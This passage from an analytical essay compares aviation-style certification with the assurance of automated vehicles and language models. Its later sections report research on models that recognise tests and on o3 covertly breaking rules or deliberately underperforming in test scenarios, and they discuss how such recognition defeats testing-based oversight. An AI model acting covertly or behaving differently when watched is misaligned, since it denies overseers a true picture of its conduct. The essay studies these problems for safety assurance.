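Developers can build such an argument with AMLAS, a method from the University of York. It has six stages, from setting the scope to putting the trained model into the finished system, and requires 34 pieces of documentation. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK, an emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. When radar indicates a collision within four seconds, a network with about 7.5 million weights and biases checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

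The top-level claim is that SMIRK brakes if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. The team divided this claim into recognising pedestrians and rejecting other objects, then set numerical targets. A table links most of the requirements to data requirements, such as including pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.

The team generated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. They trained the network on three of the figures and tested it on two others. Engineers who had not developed the network then verified it on the last three: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

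| Requirement | Target | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

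The anomaly detector reduced false detections enough to meet the target, but it also made the system miss nearby pedestrians almost 18 times as often. About 92% of the extra misses involved the construction worker. The training figures all wore casual or business clothes, so the detector may have treated work clothes as an anomaly. The system still passed because the target applies to the average over all the figures.

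In the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. The complete system, at 2.3%, meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. An ordinary document review could catch this discrepancy.

The team then tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity each time, but in two scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 or 20 metres away. In 13 scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked.

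These results are for one upright pedestrian on an empty country road in clear daylight. The 208,884 verification images show only three people in scripted scenes, so the images are far from independent. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

They also found that the network could not distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes until they added images of cylinders to the training data. Presumably it had learned to detect anything that stood out in an empty landscape. The team discovered this only because they had thought to include other objects in their tests.

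### What the law requires

In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, as the Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks them once they are in use. NHTSA has no standard for the design of driving software, but it can investigate defects and require recalls. Its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires cars to stop for a dummy pedestrian in tests, whatever software they use. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

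Many countries also base their vehicle approvals on rules from a United Nations forum. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation, number 185 in the adopted text published by GlobalAutoRegs, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. It is probably not yet in force, because UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption.

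| Rules | Check before use on the road | Must an outsider examine the network's design? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | None; the manufacturer certifies the vehicle | No |
| UN Regulation 157 (2020): automated lane keeping | An authority audits safety documents and tests the vehicle | Only the overall design and safety concept |
| UN Regulation 171 (2024): driver assistance | An authority audits safety documents and tests the vehicle, including how it monitors the driver | Only the overall design and safety concept |
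| EU Regulation 2022/1426: fully automated vehicles | An authority audits documents and safety management, and tests the vehicle | Only the overall design and safety concept |
| UN Regulation 185 (2026): driverless systems | An authority assesses the safety case and safety management | Only as far as the safety case covers it |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises vehicles that pass a "self-driving test" | The Act does not require it; detailed rules are due by 2027 |

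An authority may ask for more than these minimum checks, and a good safety case should explain how developers trained and tested a network. But none of the rules requires anything like the tracing that aviation developers must do from each requirement to the code.

Regulation 185 moves further from fixed tests towards argument. According to a UN session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that a companion text, written for countries such as the United States to adopt into their own law, does not set a single performance limit either. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules the beginning of a framework rather than a definitive validation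 of the technology.

Several of these laws use human drivers as a reference. Regulation 157 includes a model of a skilled driver who brakes 0.75 seconds after perceiving that another car is cutting in. The automated system should avoid any collision that this driver could. The British Act aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers. The EU regulation suggests, as an example, a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation.

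### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. The system can steer, accelerate and brake while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla supplied documents on more than 400 requirements, some under Regulation 171 and others under an exemption for new technology.

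In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says it carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Its data experts checked Tesla's statistics, which compared cars using the system with recent Teslas without it. This comparison is fairer than one with all cars, many of which are older and less safe.

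The evidence RDW describes concerns how the car and driver behave. RDW does not mention examining how the network reaches its decisions. Much of the file is confidential, so the authority may have seen more than it describes, and outsiders have to rely heavily on its judgement. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that emails obtained by Reuters show Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review.

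RDW reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas then drove about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with no relevant incidents. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate of fatal crashes for human drivers in the United States at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have only about 0.2 fatal crashes on average over the same distance. The record is therefore encouraging about common failures but provides almost no evidence about fatal ones. RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, which should help it notice problems sooner.

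One dispute was about a visible feature of Tesla's FSD, which let drivers set a speed up to 50% over the limit. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argued that this broke UN and EU rules (ETSC, 2026). In November, RDW approved a reduction to 10% (Afonso, 2026).

The approval is provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands. Other countries can choose to recognise it, and Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, counted 12 of the EU's 27 members in support by late November. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) reports that Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and that an EU-wide vote may take place on 15 December. The European Commission wants further safety changes first, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

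The case for approval depends on drivers paying attention. RDW first called the system safer than other driver assistance because it monitors drivers strictly, and later called it "at least as safe". In the United States, where Tesla uses different software, a congressman has asked NHTSA whether the monitoring works, after people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep. If the monitoring does not work, drivers can no longer easily control the hazard when the system misses a pedestrian, so the hazard belongs at a higher ASIL.

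### Crash rates of driverless fleets

The best evidence about driverless cars comes from the American company Waymo. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
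| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. It leaves out human drivers' crashes on motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

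Roughly 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human drivers' injury crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human drivers' rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The average human drives an older car than Waymo's, but this explains little of the difference in injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

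Other criticisms are harder to answer. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo's cities get almost no snow, and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The total distance is still too short to estimate the death rate precisely, since human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over it. Waymo also updates its software, so the miles were driven by many versions rather than a single fixed one.

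The reduction in injuries is probably too large for these problems to reverse. But the comparison became possible only after the cars had been on the road for years. Waymo says that these figures do not establish whether its system is "safe enough", and that it decides this through its safety case before each release. The public can check the crash counts much more easily than the safety case.

### Behaviour that testing missed

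Recalls and investigations have exposed behaviour that good average performance can hide. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites reports of two cases. In San Francisco in 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a collision, but the developers had not prepared the car for someone being underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits. In 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software after a crash in Las Vegas in which one of its vehicles had wrongly predicted another car's movement.

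Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with their lights flashing. Austin's school district had reported further violations after an update meant to correct the problem. No child was injured in those incidents, so they did not appear in the injury statistics. Every car in the fleet ran the same software, so this was a systematic failure.

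Conventional software could also have responded incorrectly to a school bus, and public reports do not show how much a neural network contributed to the fault in any of these cases. If a network did cause a fault, engineers would have had no written rule to correct.

### Human driving as the standard

Road regulators have accepted behavioural evidence for functions that aviation authorities still exclude. Pedestrian detection in a driverless car is rated ASIL D because a failure can kill someone and nobody on board can intervene. EASA does not yet consider learned components at its two highest levels. European road authorities do audit the manufacturer's safety argument, though, and with driver assistance a person remains in charge. In the United States, driverless cars need no federal approval of their software.

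Federal law never required outsiders to examine the design of conventional car software, so the lack of such a requirement for neural networks does not mean that road regulators relaxed the law. Carmakers have, however, moved away from what their own voluntary standard recommends at ASIL D.

Defenders of this approach make a good case that human driving is the fair comparison. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash about every 80 million miles, or every 2.7 million hours at 30 miles per hour. Aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition is nearly 400 times stricter. Holding cars to that limit could keep a system safer than human drivers off the road while people go on dying in ordinary crashes. Road injuries are also common enough for developers to measure a large fleet's performance, while catastrophic failures in airliners are too rare to measure this way.

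Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers works well for setting an overall target, but less well as a reason to ignore the design. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than people do and still create a new danger for one group, such as children getting off a bus, who did not agree to accept that risk in exchange for fewer crashes at junctions. Britain's "careful and competent" driver is therefore a better reference than the average driver, because such a driver has few crashes and also stops for school buses. To apply that test, an authority would need evidence about particular situations, including ones that have not yet caused injuries.

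## What the comparison implies for general-purpose AI models

Every system discussed so far has one job, such as driving a car or reading airport signs. A large language model, a network trained to continue text, can translate a contract, write software or give medical advice, and its developer does not know which of these a user will ask for. Certification starts with engineers grading the worst effect of a function's failure, which is hard when the use is unknown. The same kind of mistake might spoil a holiday plan or lead a nurse to give the wrong dose. Either the developer must assume the worst use and apply the highest assurance level to the whole model, or someone must assess each use separately.

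### The conventional demands applied to a language model

Developers can write requirements for a language model, and several companies publish long documents on how their models should behave, consisting largely of general aims and prohibitions. A complete set of requirements in DO-178C's sense would account for everything the program does, but a language model's user supplies most of the requirement by typing a request. Under the strict definition, nearly every ability of the model is an unintended function. Translating Welsh recipes and finding weaknesses in a hospital's computers both count, because they are not in the requirements.

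An airline that uses a model only to rebook passengers could write fairly complete requirements for that service. But the model's other abilities would remain in the same weights, and a passenger might find a way to use them.

The operational design domain is harder to bound for a language model than for a camera-based sign detector. Engineers can set limits on distance, fog and blur for the detector. They could limit a language model to listed languages, subjects and lengths of text, but a prompt of 1,000 word pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Most are nonsense, as most combinations of pixels are, but people keep writing new ones that make sense. Unlike the bad weather a detector faces, some of these prompts are designed to make the model misbehave. If the model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results, its actions also change its next inputs.

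Code coverage is as uninformative for general-purpose models as for a small network, and Ren and colleagues found that neuron coverage of language models responded mostly to new inputs rather than to errors. Testers could instead cover combinations of subject, language and type of request, but this can still miss failures. Levy and Perl cite an experiment in which leading models shifted between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5 to 20% after minor changes in syntax. A tester who had covered every subject could still have missed this, just as a tester of the sign detector could overlook snow.

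An independent reviewer would face the same problem with weights as in smaller networks, on a much larger scale, and explanations of single answers have the same limits as they do for images. The training data are readable, but there is too much to read. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to get through ten trillion words. Reviewers can learn more from the tasks and scoring rules that developers use in training, because a person can spot a badly written rule that rewards cheating. Checking these tasks and rules is a real design review, but it covers the training rather than what the model learned.

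### Certifying the instructions instead of the model

Zietsman accepts that the model cannot meet these demands and proposes applying them to the documents that direct it. The main example is a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user's first message. Each document should link its claims to ways of checking them and specify what evidence would be sufficient and when the document stops being valid.

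The rule on validity comes from DO-330, the aviation standard for qualifying software tools. If a tool changes, its users must analyse the effects and renew the affected parts of its qualification. If only the environment it runs in changes, they must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. A company that has tested its instructions on a language model has no comparable duty when the supplier updates the model. None of the 34 documents that Zietsman examined stated a condition under which it would expire.

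Zietsman also found that 32 of the 34 documents scored below half marks on seven criteria. This figure is weaker evidence because Zietsman designed the criteria, AI models did the scoring, and no data connect a low score with a later failure. The paper partly acknowledges this circularity. Under an earlier version with five criteria, 37% of documents failed. The share rose to 94% after Zietsman added two more criteria, including the expiry condition that every document lacked.

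The best argument for the proposal is that vague requirements are easier to miss with a language model. A programmer who reads "flaps in the landing position" has to ask for an angle before writing the code. A language model will produce some answer to a vague instruction, so nothing in the process forces anyone to notice the gap. Careful instructions therefore matter more for a language model than for a program, but they correspond only to high-level requirements. Combined with tests, they would give roughly the evidence that DO-178C requires at Level D. Zietsman also concedes that a complete document cannot by itself constrain what the model does.

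Zietsman's diagnosis that non-determinism is the problem is less convincing. The paper quotes *CoDANN II*, EASA's second study with Daedalean, as saying that the "link between requirements and implementation" is statistical, but that would be true even of a model that always gave the same answer to the same input. ACAS Xu, Zietsman's own example of a deterministic system, also needed new assurance methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* attributes the problem to starting development from data instead of requirements, which fits both cases.

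Random outputs mainly increase the number of test runs needed. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 100 runs, a single test will miss the problem 99% of the time, and testers need about 460 runs of that prompt without a dangerous answer to rule out such a rate with 99% confidence. Turning off random sampling would make these repeated runs unnecessary.

### Where EASA draws the line

EASA's draft concept paper of June 2026 covers only AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the paper places artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any task, outside "the boundaries of what can presently be certified". It does cover language models, but strictly limits how critical their function may be. An applicant could therefore propose a language model for a defined, low-risk task, but could not ask EASA to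 certify it as generally safe. The paper is only guidance for later rules, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency's first proposed rules leave generative AI for a future extension.

EASA's draft also proposes that a system which demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally counted only the harm from a failure, so this change could matter to supporters of general models, who often point to the models' benefits.

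Language models are easier to bring into aviation as development tools than as software that runs on the aircraft. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. An engineer could ask a language model to write the code for the landing-gear horn, then trace, test and review that code as usual. If the model had added the stray airspeed check in line 5, the engineer would find it because it traces to no requirement. Nobody would need to understand the language model, because only the code it wrote would run on the aircraft, and people can understand that code.

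### Systems that can recognise a test

All the statistical methods described earlier assume that tests sample the conditions a system will meet in service. A system that detects tests and behaves differently during them breaks that assumption. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers had written that software deliberately, and researchers later found the responsible code. A language model could learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, and researchers would then have no such code to find.

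Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

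Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) examined this in OpenAI's o3 model by putting it in more than 180 situations where it could act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The model did so in 13% of cases. After it was trained to reason about written rules against such behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4%.

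A certifier would welcome that result, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that treating the situation as a test made the model act covertly less often, and that not treating it as one made it do so more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests rather than from better behaviour in general, and the two headline rates don't show how much. The situations were also designed to elicit covert actions, so 13% is not an estimate of how often o3 acted covertly in normal use.

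Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 100, recognises nine tests in ten, and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. Testers will measure a rate of one in 1,000. If they instead see no failures in 4,600 tests, they can rule out a measured rate that high with 99% confidence, but the model could still misbehave in close to one real task in 100. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results puts an upper limit on how often it misbehaves in real use.

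A language model may behave differently because it is being tested. This is worse than an ordinary mismatch between test and service, because further tests may have the same problem. Developers who have tested a sign detector only in summer, by contrast, can test it again in winter.

Testers could use inputs from real work, so that nothing in them reveals a test. EASA's draft allows something similar, called "shadow operations", in which a system processes real data to build up service experience. This works best for a model that only gives advice. An agent that sends a command and gets no real response could infer that its actions have no effect. Monitoring the model in service avoids artificial tests, but detects misbehaviour only after it has begun.

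### What each side would have to establish

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes an alternative to testing. The approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does not. This is the most direct answer to the problem above, because a valid proof holds whether or not the system can recognise a test.

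Supporters of this view have to show that someone can write an accurate enough model of the world and a specification that covers the harm. Much of the physics needed to model a chemical plant is known, but a world model for medical advice would have to include what patients do with the advice. "Harmful advice" also has no mathematical definition, unlike the collision-avoidance rules. However, supporters do not need to verify the whole language model. It could write a control program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small conventional checker could accept or reject the pair. This seems the most promising form of the idea, but it covers only tasks whose results people can specify.

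Belrose and Pope argue almost the opposite in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). People influence other people and animals with rewards, punishments and persuasion, without seeing or editing their brains. Developers of a neural network can read every weight, calculate how each one affects the error and adjust them all. They can also run the same model repeatedly in any situation they choose. On this view, developers can inspect and change a trained network far more than an airline can inspect and change a pilot, yet authorities license pilots based on exams, supervised flying and medical checks.

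The comparison with pilots is fair, and it shows that society does not demand design understanding of everything it trusts. But access to a network lets developers influence it without necessarily knowing what it will do. Training reduced the toy warning network's error, for example, without giving anyone a reason for the weight of 1.46. Belrose and Pope would have to show, in a way outsiders can check, that such adjustments also fix behaviour in rare situations that training did not include. In the o3 experiment, training greatly reduced the bad behaviour, as they would predict, but the researchers could not tell how far the reduction extended beyond tests. The comparison with pilots is also limited because copies of a model share the same faults, while pilots differ from one another.

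Others think aviation's standard suits narrow functions that stay the same for years, and that safety cases and outside audits are the realistic option for general models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, is close to this position. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. People who hold this view need to show that reviewers would reject a bad safety case, since otherwise it may only record the developer's confidence. The reviewers would need enough access to find the flaw, criteria for deciding that it is serious, and authority to stop the project.

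### What developers and governments ask for now

OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and the journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A team member who did not write the safety argument looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The developers also track whether models change their behaviour after detecting a test.

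In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the controls across the life of a model, which is contained during research, tested and monitored while staff use it, and given further safeguards at release.

The dissenting report resembles the independent verification that DO-178C requires at Levels A and B. It is stricter in one respect, because its author has to look for faults rather than work through a checklist. The timing has no real parallel in aviation software, where an unfinished program on a test bench endangers nobody. In aviation and rail, however, someone outside the project team assesses the evidence against a published standard. OpenAI's guidelines give auditors access to check the argument, but the company's leaders make the decision.

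The United States relies on voluntary commitments. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating new models, and that the executive order behind it expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. Several AI companies have since agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors.

The FAA's auditors compare a project with plans the agency has seen and with publicly available objectives. Outsiders cannot make a similar comparison if an AI company's framework is unpublished. In September, OpenAI supported a California bill on standards for AI auditors. An audit of internal controls could establish that a company followed its own procedures, which is closer to aviation's quality assurance than to a review of the design.

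The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate and test them, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. As Levy and Perl note, these requirements apply when training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Aviation instead sets a program's level by the worst effect of a failure, so even a tiny program can be Level A. The computing threshold substitutes for a hazard assessment, which nobody can complete for a model with no fixed use, but it may miss a small model used where failures are dangerous.

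Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says they must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally that might circumvent oversight.

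These European rules address a failure familiar from the 737 MAX, where different people knew parts of a danger and nobody was responsible for all of it. The rules do not require anyone to trace a model's behaviour to a requirement or show that the model contains no unintended function. The person responsible for a risk at an AI company will still have to judge it largely from tests, some of which the model may be able to recognise as tests.
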